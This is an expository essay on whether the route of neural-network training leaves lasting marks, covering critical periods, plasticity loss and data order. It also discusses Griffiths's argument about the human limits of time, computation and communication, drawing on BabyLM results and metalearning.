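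The condition about lasting states also has a weakness, because a network can stay for a long time in a region where the error is high but the slope is almost flat. How long a set of weights lasts depends on the slope, and only indirectly on how well the network does its task. Unlike a species at a local optimum, which has no improvement close by, a network on a flat stretch may have one nearby and be approaching it very slowly.

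Selective breeding is the closest biological parallel to gradient descent, because in both cases a person's aims replace survival as the criterion. But a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to be born before choosing it, while gradient descent calculates the change it will make.

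## Whether the route of training leaves permanent marks, 2017 to 2026

Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights left by earlier steps, so path dependence is at least possible. Most experiments on it use small image networks. The comparisons of data order in language models described below date from 2025 and 2026.

### Critical learning periods

A critical period is a window early in an animal's life when a sensory deficit can permanently impair a skill. About one adult in fifty has amblyopia, or reduced sharpness of vision in one eye, because a squint, cataract or similar defect went uncorrected for too long. Biologists attribute such windows to biochemical changes that regulate how easily the brain rewires itself. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar window in artificial neural networks, which have no biochemistry.

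They trained networks to sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training data), they restored the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network therefore saw as many sharp images as a control network trained only on sharp ones.

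The network recovered if the blur ended early, but if it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network finished with up to three times as many errors as the control. Kittens with one eye closed from birth show a similar decline in visual acuity the longer the eye stays closed. In another series of runs, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network would normally be learning fastest, and had little or no effect later.

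Other disturbances did less damage:

| Early training on | Lasting effect on the network | Comparison in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | Up to three times the errors | Closing one eye of a kitten causes lasting loss of acuity |
| Random noise | Some loss, but less than from blur | Rearing in darkness lengthens the critical period and does less harm |
| Upside-down images | Little or none | Adult humans adapt to an inverted view |
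| Shuffled class labels | Little or none | |

Blur is probably worse than noise because blurred photographs train the network to classify without fine detail, while noise contains no information about photographs.

Achille and colleagues still found a critical period, though a longer one, when they kept the step size constant, so the training schedule alone does not explain it. They ran this test because the step size in the original experiment shrank by 3 percent per epoch. By epoch 60 it was about a sixth of its starting value, so sharp images that arrived late could change the weights only a little. The critical period also appeared in two other architectures and with a different variant of gradient descent, and adding layers made the damage worse.

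The researchers tracked changes inside the networks using the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights shifts the predictions. The total rose quickly at the start of normal training and then fell, even though accuracy was still improving. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. A normally trained network relied mostly on its middle layers, whereas one that had trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied on its top layers and continued to do so after the sharp images returned.

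*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) replicated the drop in accuracy and added a test with no blur, in which networks that first trained on only 1,000 images finished with lower accuracy, even after 160 more epochs on the full data set. This is cleaner evidence of path dependence than the blur test, because a small sample of photographs still shows fine detail accurately. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extended the finding to networks whose layers only multiply and add.

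Early experience can also leave a mark that is not a weakness. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that were trained on one language and then switched abruptly and completely to another. The models kept traces of the first language, as some international adoptees do. Their capacity to change stayed constant throughout training, so biological maturation could not have preserved the traces. The paper concludes that learning should be the default explanation for such effects, and that anyone who attributes them to maturation must show what it adds to that explanation.

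In experiments by Achille and colleagues, 160 epochs of ordinary training did not overcome the damage. They wrote that no amount of additional training could, but this claim is broader than their experiments support, because a different training method might overcome it.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning, even without a bad start. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic study of this decline. A network that has lost plasticity does badly on new examples. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old examples after learning new ones.

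Their main test used 1,000 classes of photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and there were about half a million possible pairs. The network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. Before the next task, the experimenters reset the weights leading into the two output units and kept the rest. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

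The networks classified up to 88 percent of the test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89 to 77 percent.

In a second test, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 5 classes, then 10, and so on up to 100, keeping the old classes each time. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5 percent less accurate at the end. The two networks had the same final objective and data, so the difference between them nearly fits the definition of path dependence. The order of the classes did not seem to matter, since accuracy on a class was unrelated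 to when the network was first trained on it.

The most drastic failure occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot improved at walking for about 3 million time steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The floor and the reward never changed, but the robot's behaviour altered the data it learned from. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues had already found in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that programs cycling through a series of Atari games lose the ability to learn to play well.

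Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output. In a common type of unit, the output and its slope are both zero whenever the input is negative, so gradient descent cannot revive such a unit if it is silent for every example. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found a related warning sign. Before a network fails to learn a new task, the error surface at the start of that task has gone flat in most of the directions that matter. This resembles the kernel with eigenvalues near zero, where gradient descent hardly reduces the corresponding error patterns.

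Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w*'s are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its output drops to zero, its score halves about every 69 steps. Occasionally the program takes the unit with the lowest score in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit can't be replaced during a grace period, which gives it time to become useful. In the 100-class test, this method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and it eliminated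 the loss of plasticity.

The method combines gradient descent with random variation and selection among units. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component of this kind, but their own results are mixed. On the ImageNet tasks, a network trained with a simple penalty on large weights and no added randomness kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In the 100-class test, however, the standard system already included that penalty and still lost plasticity. Whether or not randomness is needed, the loss of plasticity comes from the training method and is not inherent in neural networks, so a developer can prevent it without starting over.

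Dohare and colleagues did not run a systematic study on LLMs because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested small language models, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the layers that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on a series of languages, and the experimenters measured how well they could then learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning it. Larger models held out longer, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights. The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so it does not require sudden changes of task.

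Developers commonly increase training data at least in proportion to a model's size, so a delay that grows more slowly than that would eventually be too short. But the largest model in the experiment was hundreds of times smaller than many commercial LLMs, and the trend may not hold at that scale.

Starting again is not always better. *FIRE* (2026) pretrained a language model with 100 million weights on one collection of text, then continued on a mixture of that text and a larger collection. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the model did in the second. But resetting all the weights did no better, because it also erased what the model had learned in the first stage. The paper's own method, which reinitializes the weights while trying to preserve earlier learning, gave a better compromise.

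### The same image from two histories

A network's accuracy may not reveal all the lasting effects of how it was trained. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull but acquired it in very different ways.

The original came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network generated each image. It took a pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and distance from the centre, and returned that pixel's colour. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program varied the parents' networks to produce the next generation. It could change weights at random and add neurons and connections. The site set no target, and visitors chose whatever looked interesting to them.

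Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two images look identical.

Each hidden neuron has a value at every pixel, so it can also be displayed as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. A neuron that outputs exp(−*x*²) can create this symmetry because it has the same value at *x* and −*x*. Later neurons can use that output to produce both halves of the face at once. In the network trained by gradient descent, the hidden neurons show irregular patterns, and only the output is symmetric.

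Changing one weight at a time shows the difference. In the bred network, changing one weight alters the height of the mouth and changing another makes the skull wink, but the image still looks like a skull. In the other network, changing any weight distorts the image in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several separate mechanisms handle one regularity, such as symmetry, and entangled because features that ought to be independent change together. They hypothesise that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, and that in large models these may impair creativity, further learning and performance on unfamiliar material.

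They attribute the difference partly to the order in which features appeared. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry and a face came later, so the skull inherited both. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture directly and learned its left and right sides separately. An LLM is likewise trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time in pretraining, and it may learn makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly.

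The experiment does not isolate the effect of learning order. The bred network also grew from a smaller one, and people guided it at every generation, whereas its copy was trained only on the final image. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm with a Picbreeder image as an explicit target, and the resulting networks were larger than the originals. This is limited evidence that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. A more direct test would train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, in order, and then on the skull.

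The test of changing weights also favours the bred network. Picbreeder makes offspring partly by changing weights, and visitors tended to continue lineages whose offspring looked interesting, so they unintentionally selected for networks that produce a sensible picture when a weight is changed. The copy's training did not reward that property.

The result is much harder to apply to LLMs, because an LLM performs the same operation in many contexts and may benefit from reusing one mechanism, whereas a network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from a mechanism that could draw others. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training networks on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether the representation becomes unified.

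The evidence Kumar and colleagues give from large models is suggestive at most. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. A residual bias toward common images would explain that failure equally well, and the model has since been superseded. Kumar and colleagues say such errors may disappear because a model has developed a unified mechanism, or merely because its separate mechanisms cover more cases. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute from answers alone. Researchers would have to examine the mechanisms directly, or measure how easily models with equal scores learn something new.

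### Evidence that different routes lead to similar results

If the route mattered a great deal, gradient descent should favour different solutions from a method with no route at all. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. The method with no route is to draw all of a network's weights at random, repeatedly, until the network fits the training data perfectly. This would take far too long, so the paper estimated the results with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

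In the main experiment, networks learned to tell odd from even using 10,000 handwritten digits. Mingard and colleagues recorded how each network labelled 100 new digits and counted each distinct set of labels as a different solution, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible solutions. They trained a million networks by gradient descent from different random weights and drew a million samples from the approximation.

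A few tens of solutions accounted for 90 percent of the results, and they were the same ones for gradient descent and random sampling. The rates at which the two methods found a given solution were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Results were broadly similar for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with other variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is already in the architecture before training begins. The choice of method still made a small difference, as gradient descent mislabelled an average of 1.88 percent of the new digits, compared with 1.61 percent for random sampling.

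This is strong evidence that chance variations in the route matter little for simple tasks with fixed data, but it does not contradict the findings on critical periods, where the early data were different. It also has little bearing on the skull networks, because Mingard and colleagues compared only outputs, and by that standard the two networks are the same solution.

Researchers have also studied whether separately trained networks are as far apart as their weights suggest. They mix two networks with weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ by computing (1 − *t*)*θ*₁ + *tθ*₂ for values of *t* between 0 and 1. A straight low-error path connects the two networks if the error stays low for every *t*, and a rise in error between them is called a barrier.

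A barrier can arise merely from the order of a network's neurons. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute |*x*| as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), with incoming weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the outputs the same. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every *x*. Anyone who compares networks this way must therefore match up their neurons first.

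*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts the main results. In 2018 two groups found curved low-error paths between separately trained networks. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found straight low-error paths between networks that had shared an early stage of training and then continued with different random choices. In 2022 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that such straight paths connect most networks trained by gradient descent, even without a shared start, once their neurons are reordered to match.

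Frankle's result supports both sides of the argument. After the shared stage, the networks ended up in the same region despite different random choices, so later chance events matter little. But the result suggests that something early in training determines which region a network ends up in, which fits the finding that early blur does the most harm.

Entezari's conjecture would imply that many apparent differences between networks are only differences in how their neurons are numbered. The evidence for it is partial. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes matching two networks at a time from a stronger version, in which a single ordering of each network's neurons connects it to all the others. The paper found only early signs that the stronger version may hold, with barriers among three networks falling as the networks became wider.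 According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), earlier work showed that even after matching, the neurons' outputs can vary too little in a mixed network, which requires a separate repair.

A low-error path also doesn't prove that the networks at its ends work the same way. Error is an average over a data set, and *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) examines networks that do well on the same data using different mechanisms.

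### The order of data in language-model training

Many recent recipes for pretraining LLMs increase the share of mathematics and code toward the end. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this practice. It found that literary texts were prominent among the most influential examples early in pretraining, and that scientific and technical texts became more prominent later. This finding does not show that a model trained in another order would end up worse.

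*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied the order of the training text and kept the architecture, training settings and source of data fixed. Some models trained on text in random order, and others on text sorted by the age at which children learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. A statistical model divided the training records into five phases. The models went through the same phases whatever the order, but spent different amounts of time in them. The paper concludes that a curriculum does not create new phases, but that it changes which text a model trains on during the early ones and may thereby affect its later behaviour.

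*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found a similar regularity across a wider range of models. Early in training, a model's predictions closely follow how common each word is. Word frequency then matters less, and sequences of several words matter more. At the peak of the early phase, simple statistics of this kind explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. These findings count against strong path dependence during training. They are weaker evidence about what models can do after training, since two models can pass through the same stages and still finish with different abilities.

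Where the order of training has clearly affected LLMs, the most recent training has often had the advantage. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026) adapted an LLM to a new language by training its front and rear layers one after the other. Training the front layers first barely reduced performance in translation into the new language, while training the rear layers first reduced it by almost 10 percent. For comprehension, training the rear layers first worked better. The layers trained last generally degraded less, and the paper suggests forgetting as a possible reason.

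*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that some models forget the first kind of text they learned if the later stage contains none of it. This is the opposite of a critical period, in which the earliest data have the lasting effect. It is also easier to correct, because a developer can include some of the old text in the later stage or train on it again.

Even when a later stage of training dominates, the order of the stages can remain detectable. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), experimenters trained a model on one set of invented names and then on another. They then used some of the names to teach it to report which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the remaining names, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper does not claim that models use this information in ordinary operation, so the result is evidence of a lasting mark but not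 of an inherited limit.

To test a frontier model for path dependence, a developer would need at least four complete pretraining runs, two for each of two data orders. Each run costs millions of dollars, so researchers have good reason to study the question on much smaller models.

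## Three human limits that machines need not share, 2020 to 2026

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that three limits give human intelligence its character. People have limited time, so they learn from few examples. They have limited computation because each person thinks with one small brain, and limited communication because they cannot copy that brain's contents into another. Other animals share these limits, but machines need not. Their owners can often buy more data and processors, and can copy what one machine has learned directly into another.

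Griffiths, who also worked on *Embers of Autoregression*, here takes the same teleological approach to human minds, starting from what all human problems have in common.

### Limited time and learning from few examples

A human life lasts less than a million hours, since a century has only about 877,000. People have far less time to learn some lessons, and those who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived among tigers.

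The length of a life also affects how long exploring is worthwhile. Suppose a familiar restaurant gives 6 points of enjoyment per meal, while a new one has a 30 percent chance of always giving 10 and otherwise always gives nothing. A visitor with three meals left in town can expect 17.4 points from trying the new place once and then going to the better one, compared with 18 from staying with the familiar one. With four meals left, the figures are 24.6 and 24, so exploring becomes the better choice. Griffiths therefore expects people to explore most when they are young. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a report on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, record a related observation by the psychologist Alison Gopnik that species with longer periods of immaturity tend to have more intelligent adults.

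The formal tool for learning from little data is Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of a hypothesis *h* after observing data *d*:

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

*P*(*h*) is the prior, the probability the learner gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. *P*(*d* | *h*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and *P*(*d*) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

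Suppose an unfamiliar striped animal is either dangerous and attacks in half of all encounters, or harmless and attacks in one in a hundred. After one attack, a learner who started with a prior of 50 percent for "dangerous" will be 98 percent sure, while one who started with 0.1 percent will be only 5 percent sure and will need two more attacks to pass 99 percent.

The prior is a form of inductive bias. Developers can often make up for a machine's poor bias with more data, and Griffiths notes that this usually works better than trying to design a good one. Humans have to learn from roughly the data they get, so they need good biases from the start.

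He used GPT-3, whose training text he put at over 400 billion tokens, to show how far machines have escaped this limit. A person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need about 5,070 years to say 400 billion words, but many tokens are only pieces of words. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a study of small language models, used a tokenizer that produced 1.95 tokens per word. At that rate, 400 billion tokens are about 205 billion words, which would take 2,600 years to say. The usual estimate for GPT-3's own tokens is four for every three words, which gives 3,800 years. On either estimate, the speech would last more than 20 million hours.

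### Limited computation and the cost of an answer

The classical theory of rationality tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility, however hard it is to work out which action that is. Rational meta-reasoning includes the difficulty. It tells the agent to choose the computation *c* that maximises

max over *a* of *E*<sub>*c*</sub>[*u*(*x*) | *a*] − cost(*c*)

*u*(*x*) is the utility of an outcome *x*, and *E*<sub>*c*</sub> is its expected value under the probabilities the computation produced. The agent takes the action *a* that looks best on those estimates. The formula gives the value of the resulting decision minus a penalty for the resources used to reach it.

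In the following invented example, time costs a person 1 point a minute and a machine 0.05 points:

| Strategy | Value of the answer | Net value for the person | Net value for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Think for one minute | 8 | 7 | 7.95 |
| Think for ten minutes | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |

The person should stop after a minute and the machine should continue for ten, although both follow the same rule.

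According to Griffiths, breaking a problem into subgoals saves computation, but a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts have found some moves by AI programs alien because they could not see what the moves were for. Such a move may serve no subgoal and give only a small expected advantage many steps later.

His other example is the Rubik's cube. Twenty moves are enough to solve any scrambled cube, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves and are simple enough to fit in a booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through stages, such as completing one side.

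Griffiths says that a gigantic lookup table holds the shortest solutions to the Rubik's Cube. A complete table would need about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ entries, which at one byte each would fill 43 million one-terabyte drives. Practical programs therefore combine much smaller tables with a search. Herbert Kociemba's well-known program also uses a subgoal. It first reaches a position that a restricted set of turns can solve, then uses only those turns. This supports Griffiths's explanation of subgoals, but it also shows that limited computation can constrain computers even on a Rubik's Cube.

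Limited computation may also explain some human errors. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk published by the website Edge, considers people who judge a risky act by imagining a few possible outcomes. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, someone who imagined each outcome as often as it really occurs would need 38 samples to be 99.9 percent sure of including the bullet. (Griffiths gives 51, which is the number for 99.99 percent.)

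It is quicker to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of their utility. In Russian roulette, if death counts as −1,000 and survival as +1, 99.5 percent of the imagined outcomes will be deaths. This habit leads to good decisions from very few samples, but it also makes people overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. A machine that can quickly draw thousands of samples has much less need for it.

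The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even when they know it is bad for them, and that limited calculation does not explain this. Griffiths agreed that his own account does not cover all such behaviour.

### Limited communication and culture

When a person dies, what they knew is lost unless they have passed it on. An artificial system can avoid this loss by sending its data to another copy of itself before it fails. People have to pass on knowledge indirectly, through means that Griffiths says include language, teaching, writing and scientific journals. Teaching, for example, gives a learner with little time a better selection of examples.

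The tools for studying this come from distributed computation, in which many processors with limited capacity share a problem. One example is the particle filter, which approximates Bayesian inference with a population of hypotheses. In a group of 100 people, half might believe one theory and half another. They make an observation that has a probability of 0.8 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second. If the next generation of 100 chooses its teachers in proportion to how well their theories predicted the observation, about 80 will hold the first theory. After a second observation of the same kind, about 94 will. These proportions match the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, although each person holds only one theory and nobody does the calculation.

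The model assumes that learners can tell which teachers predicted well. In a small population, a true theory can also die out by chance before the evidence favours it.

Competitive cube-solvers show how culture and limited computation interact. According to Millhouse and colleagues, David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, described how new techniques spread among these solvers. Individuals take time to master each technique, so the community improves in steps. Solvers who can see the cube choose their moves from a partial view of it, so they have less to remember but need more complicated rules. They learn those rules from other people and practise them until they become automatic.

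The three limits explain what language is good for once a species has it, and why a machine that can copy its memory directly might have less use for language. They cannot explain why only humans among vertebrates have language, because, as Griffiths acknowledges, all vertebrates share these limits.

### The data gap since 2020

LLMs now train on far more text than GPT-3 did. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) give the usual amount as trillions of words. They cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At 150 words a minute, that is about three hours of speech a day, while a single trillion words would take nearly 12,700 years to say without a break.

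Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to narrow the gap by training models on child-sized amounts of text. Entries in its Strict track may use up to 100 million words, and those in Strict-Small up to 10 million. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Models may go over their text repeatedly, up to a total of 1 billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026), so a Strict model can process 20 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

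One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best model in the results that Bazin and colleagues compare is GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 percent. A GPT-2 model, which only predicts the next word, scored 75 percent after training on 100 million words.

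Language models do worse on rarer constructions. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65 percent on a test of the constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and training on more text, up to 100 million words, did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that work with such models has not shown that a learner can acquire human syntax from about as many words as a child hears without an innate bias toward language. They add that this failure does not show the task to be impossible.

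Progress has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the Strict track did better on language tasks than GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. The best new entry averaged 58.4 points, while the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In Strict-Small, the winning entry beat GPT-BERT by one point.

The fourth challenge, in 2026, has also brought modest gains. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry that scored 59.5 percent on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would score 50. That was the highest result in the Strict track when the leaderboard had 55 entries. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, when the paper was written, the best English score on BLiMP was 80.75 percent, in the Strict track.

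Word counts omit some of what children learn from, since children also see and handle the things people talk about and get answers when they speak. *The BabyVLM Workshop* at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, addresses the same gap in models that combine language with other kinds of input. If such input closes most of the gap, children and today's text models would differ more in what they learn from than in how they learn.

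Making the training text more childlike has had mixed effects. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia or of transcribed conversation with children, though in another study child-oriented text worked better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take the lack of a consistent benefit as a sign that children and LLMs learn by different computations. The lack of a consistent benefit from speech addressed to children is weak evidence for this, because Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little such speech and still learn to talk. Bazin and colleagues reply that children's input is still speech, so the share of transcribed speech in a model's training should make some difference.

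### Limits that machines still have

Machines have limits too, though looser ones than people have. Computation costs money and uses energy, and a self-driving car has to decide in time to brake. An LLM's context, the text it can take into account at once, is finite. Griffiths himself mentions fields where data are scarce, such as particle physics and cosmology, and programs that must adapt quickly to a new user.

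He expects a machine to resemble humans most when it has all three limits, as an autonomous space probe does. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a probe there cannot wait for instructions about an immediate danger. It also has little power for computation, a slow connection for sending back what it finds and few chances to learn from its mistakes.

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, proposes building such constraints into an agent's objective, which would reward the agent for improving its predictions and penalize it for observing, acting, computing and remembering. Csaky predicts that an agent that decides as it goes how to divide a fixed budget among these activities will outperform one with a fixed schedule, and he says that failure to do so would count against his theory. He has not yet reported a test. He also proposes measuring a system's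 ability separately from how much its constraints differ from human ones, since two systems could be equally capable under very different constraints.

Communication between LLM agents shows how hard it is to test Griffiths's argument on LLMs. Agents that work together often exchange written messages, even when they are copies of one model. This looks like a human solution to a human limit, because what an agent learns during a task is in its temporary storage, not in the weights it shares with the other copies. An identical copy could in principle load that storage directly, but a different model generally could not, so text is a convenient common format. However, LLMs learned language from people, so they would probably write to one another even if they didn't need to. Similarly, an LLM may divide a problem into subgoals because its training text is full of human plans, rather than because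 it needs to.

### Whether imposing the limits makes machines more human

Experiments that do not start from human text avoid this difficulty. Millhouse and colleagues summarise several that the computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen described at the Santa Fe workshop. One was for BotPrize, a competition to build human-like opponents for a video game. Miikkulainen's group evolved neural networks that played successfully but not like people. When the group imposed realistic limits on accuracy, reaction time and other abilities, human opponents found the networks' behaviour substantially more human.

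The result agrees with Griffiths's argument, but part of it follows from the set-up. Slow reactions and imperfect aim are signs of a human player, so a program given them will look more human even if its strategy stays the same. The evidence would be stronger if a limit produced a trait that the experimenters had not imposed.

Miikkulainen's other examples come closer to that. His group evolved the bodies and behaviour of virtual creatures together and made them compete, which led to behaviour that he considered remarkably animal-like. In a simulation of hyenas stealing prey from lions, which are too strong for a single hyena, a plausible path led from individual risk-taking to coordinated attacks. These results suggest that constraints can produce new strategies, but the constraints were physical weakness and competition, not the three limits on Griffiths's list.

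BabyLM imposes one of Griffiths's limits, the limit on data. Its rules restrict how many words a model trains on and how many times it passes through them, but not how much computation it uses, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. The 2025 challenge also measured how human-like the models were, using tasks such as predicting how long people take to read each word, giving invented words the endings people prefer, and learning words in the order children do.

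In the results from Charpentier and colleagues, all three versions of GPT-BERT were more human-like on these measures after 100 million words than after 10 million, under both of the organisers' scoring methods. If scarce data made models human-like, the versions with less text should have done better. However, the versions with more text were also about four times larger, which could account for the difference. GPT-2 was slightly less human-like with more text, scoring 19.8 points with 10 million words and 17.1 with 100 million.

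Skill at language tasks did not guarantee human-likeness either. The Strict-Small entry that won on language tasks scored 8.4 for human-likeness, while the winner on human-likeness scored 31.5 but did worse on the language tasks. In 2026, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reported a significant negative correlation between the order in which the official GPT-2 baseline learned words and the order in which children learn them.

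Fast learning poses a more serious problem for a simple version of the argument. Griffiths derives it from a shortage of data, but in LLMs one form of it, in-context learning, appears only when data are plentiful. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's amounts of text do not become robust at in-context learning. They cite earlier work which found that the circuits for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

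The two findings are compatible if we distinguish a learner from the process that produced it. Restricting one network's data gives it less to learn from without improving its inductive bias. A shortage of data favours fast learning only when an outer process selects, across many learners, the traits that help them learn quickly, as evolution did with animals.

Griffiths describes a way of building this into machines, called metalearning. In one version, a network starts each of many tasks with the same weights *θ* and takes one step of gradient descent on the task:

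*φ*<sub>*t*</sub> = *θ* − *α*∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*θ*)

*L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the error on task *t*, ∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub> is its slope with respect to each weight and *α* is the step size. An outer loop then adjusts *θ* to reduce the total error of the resulting networks, Σ*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*φ*<sub>*t*</sub>). The goal is to find weights from which one step is enough to perform each task well, whether or not they perform well before that step. Each task can have very little data, while the number of tasks is limited only by the developer's resources. A training process with far more data than any human has can therefore produce a machine that learns quickly, a trait Griffiths attributes to human limits.

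### Whether fewer limits make a better mind

In 2020 Griffiths wrote that machines without these human limits would have a different kind of intelligence. In 2026 he concluded that AI will be better than people in some ways and worse in others.

But a system free of all three limits might simply be better. Griffiths describes human problems as a subset of those that machines could face, and a system with more time, computation and communication can always leave some of them unused. In meta-reasoning, reducing the penalty for every computation can never lower the best achievable net value. In the table above, it raised that value from 7 to 8.5. On this view, people use subgoals and mental shortcuts because they lack the resources for anything better, and a machine that has those resources loses nothing by not using them.

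This reasoning holds for an ideal system that makes the best use of its resources. Real systems have only the abilities that their training developed, so a network that always had plenty of data may never have become good at managing with little. A machine could then be worse than people at some things because it had fewer limits during training. That would be an inherited limit, but a developer could try to remove it by rewarding economical use of resources or by metalearning. The objection therefore leaves open the possibility that AI will be worse in some ways, but counts against the idea that it must stay worse.

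Comparisons between humans and machines also depend on whether they account for the resources each uses. Griffiths estimated that the chess champion Garry Kasparov considered about three moves a second, using roughly as much power as a light bulb. He estimated about 100,000 moves a second for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, though IBM's figure was up to 200 million positions a second. Kasparov still got far more out of each position he examined. Someone who wants the strongest move will prefer the computer, but someone designing a space probe may care more about performance per watt.

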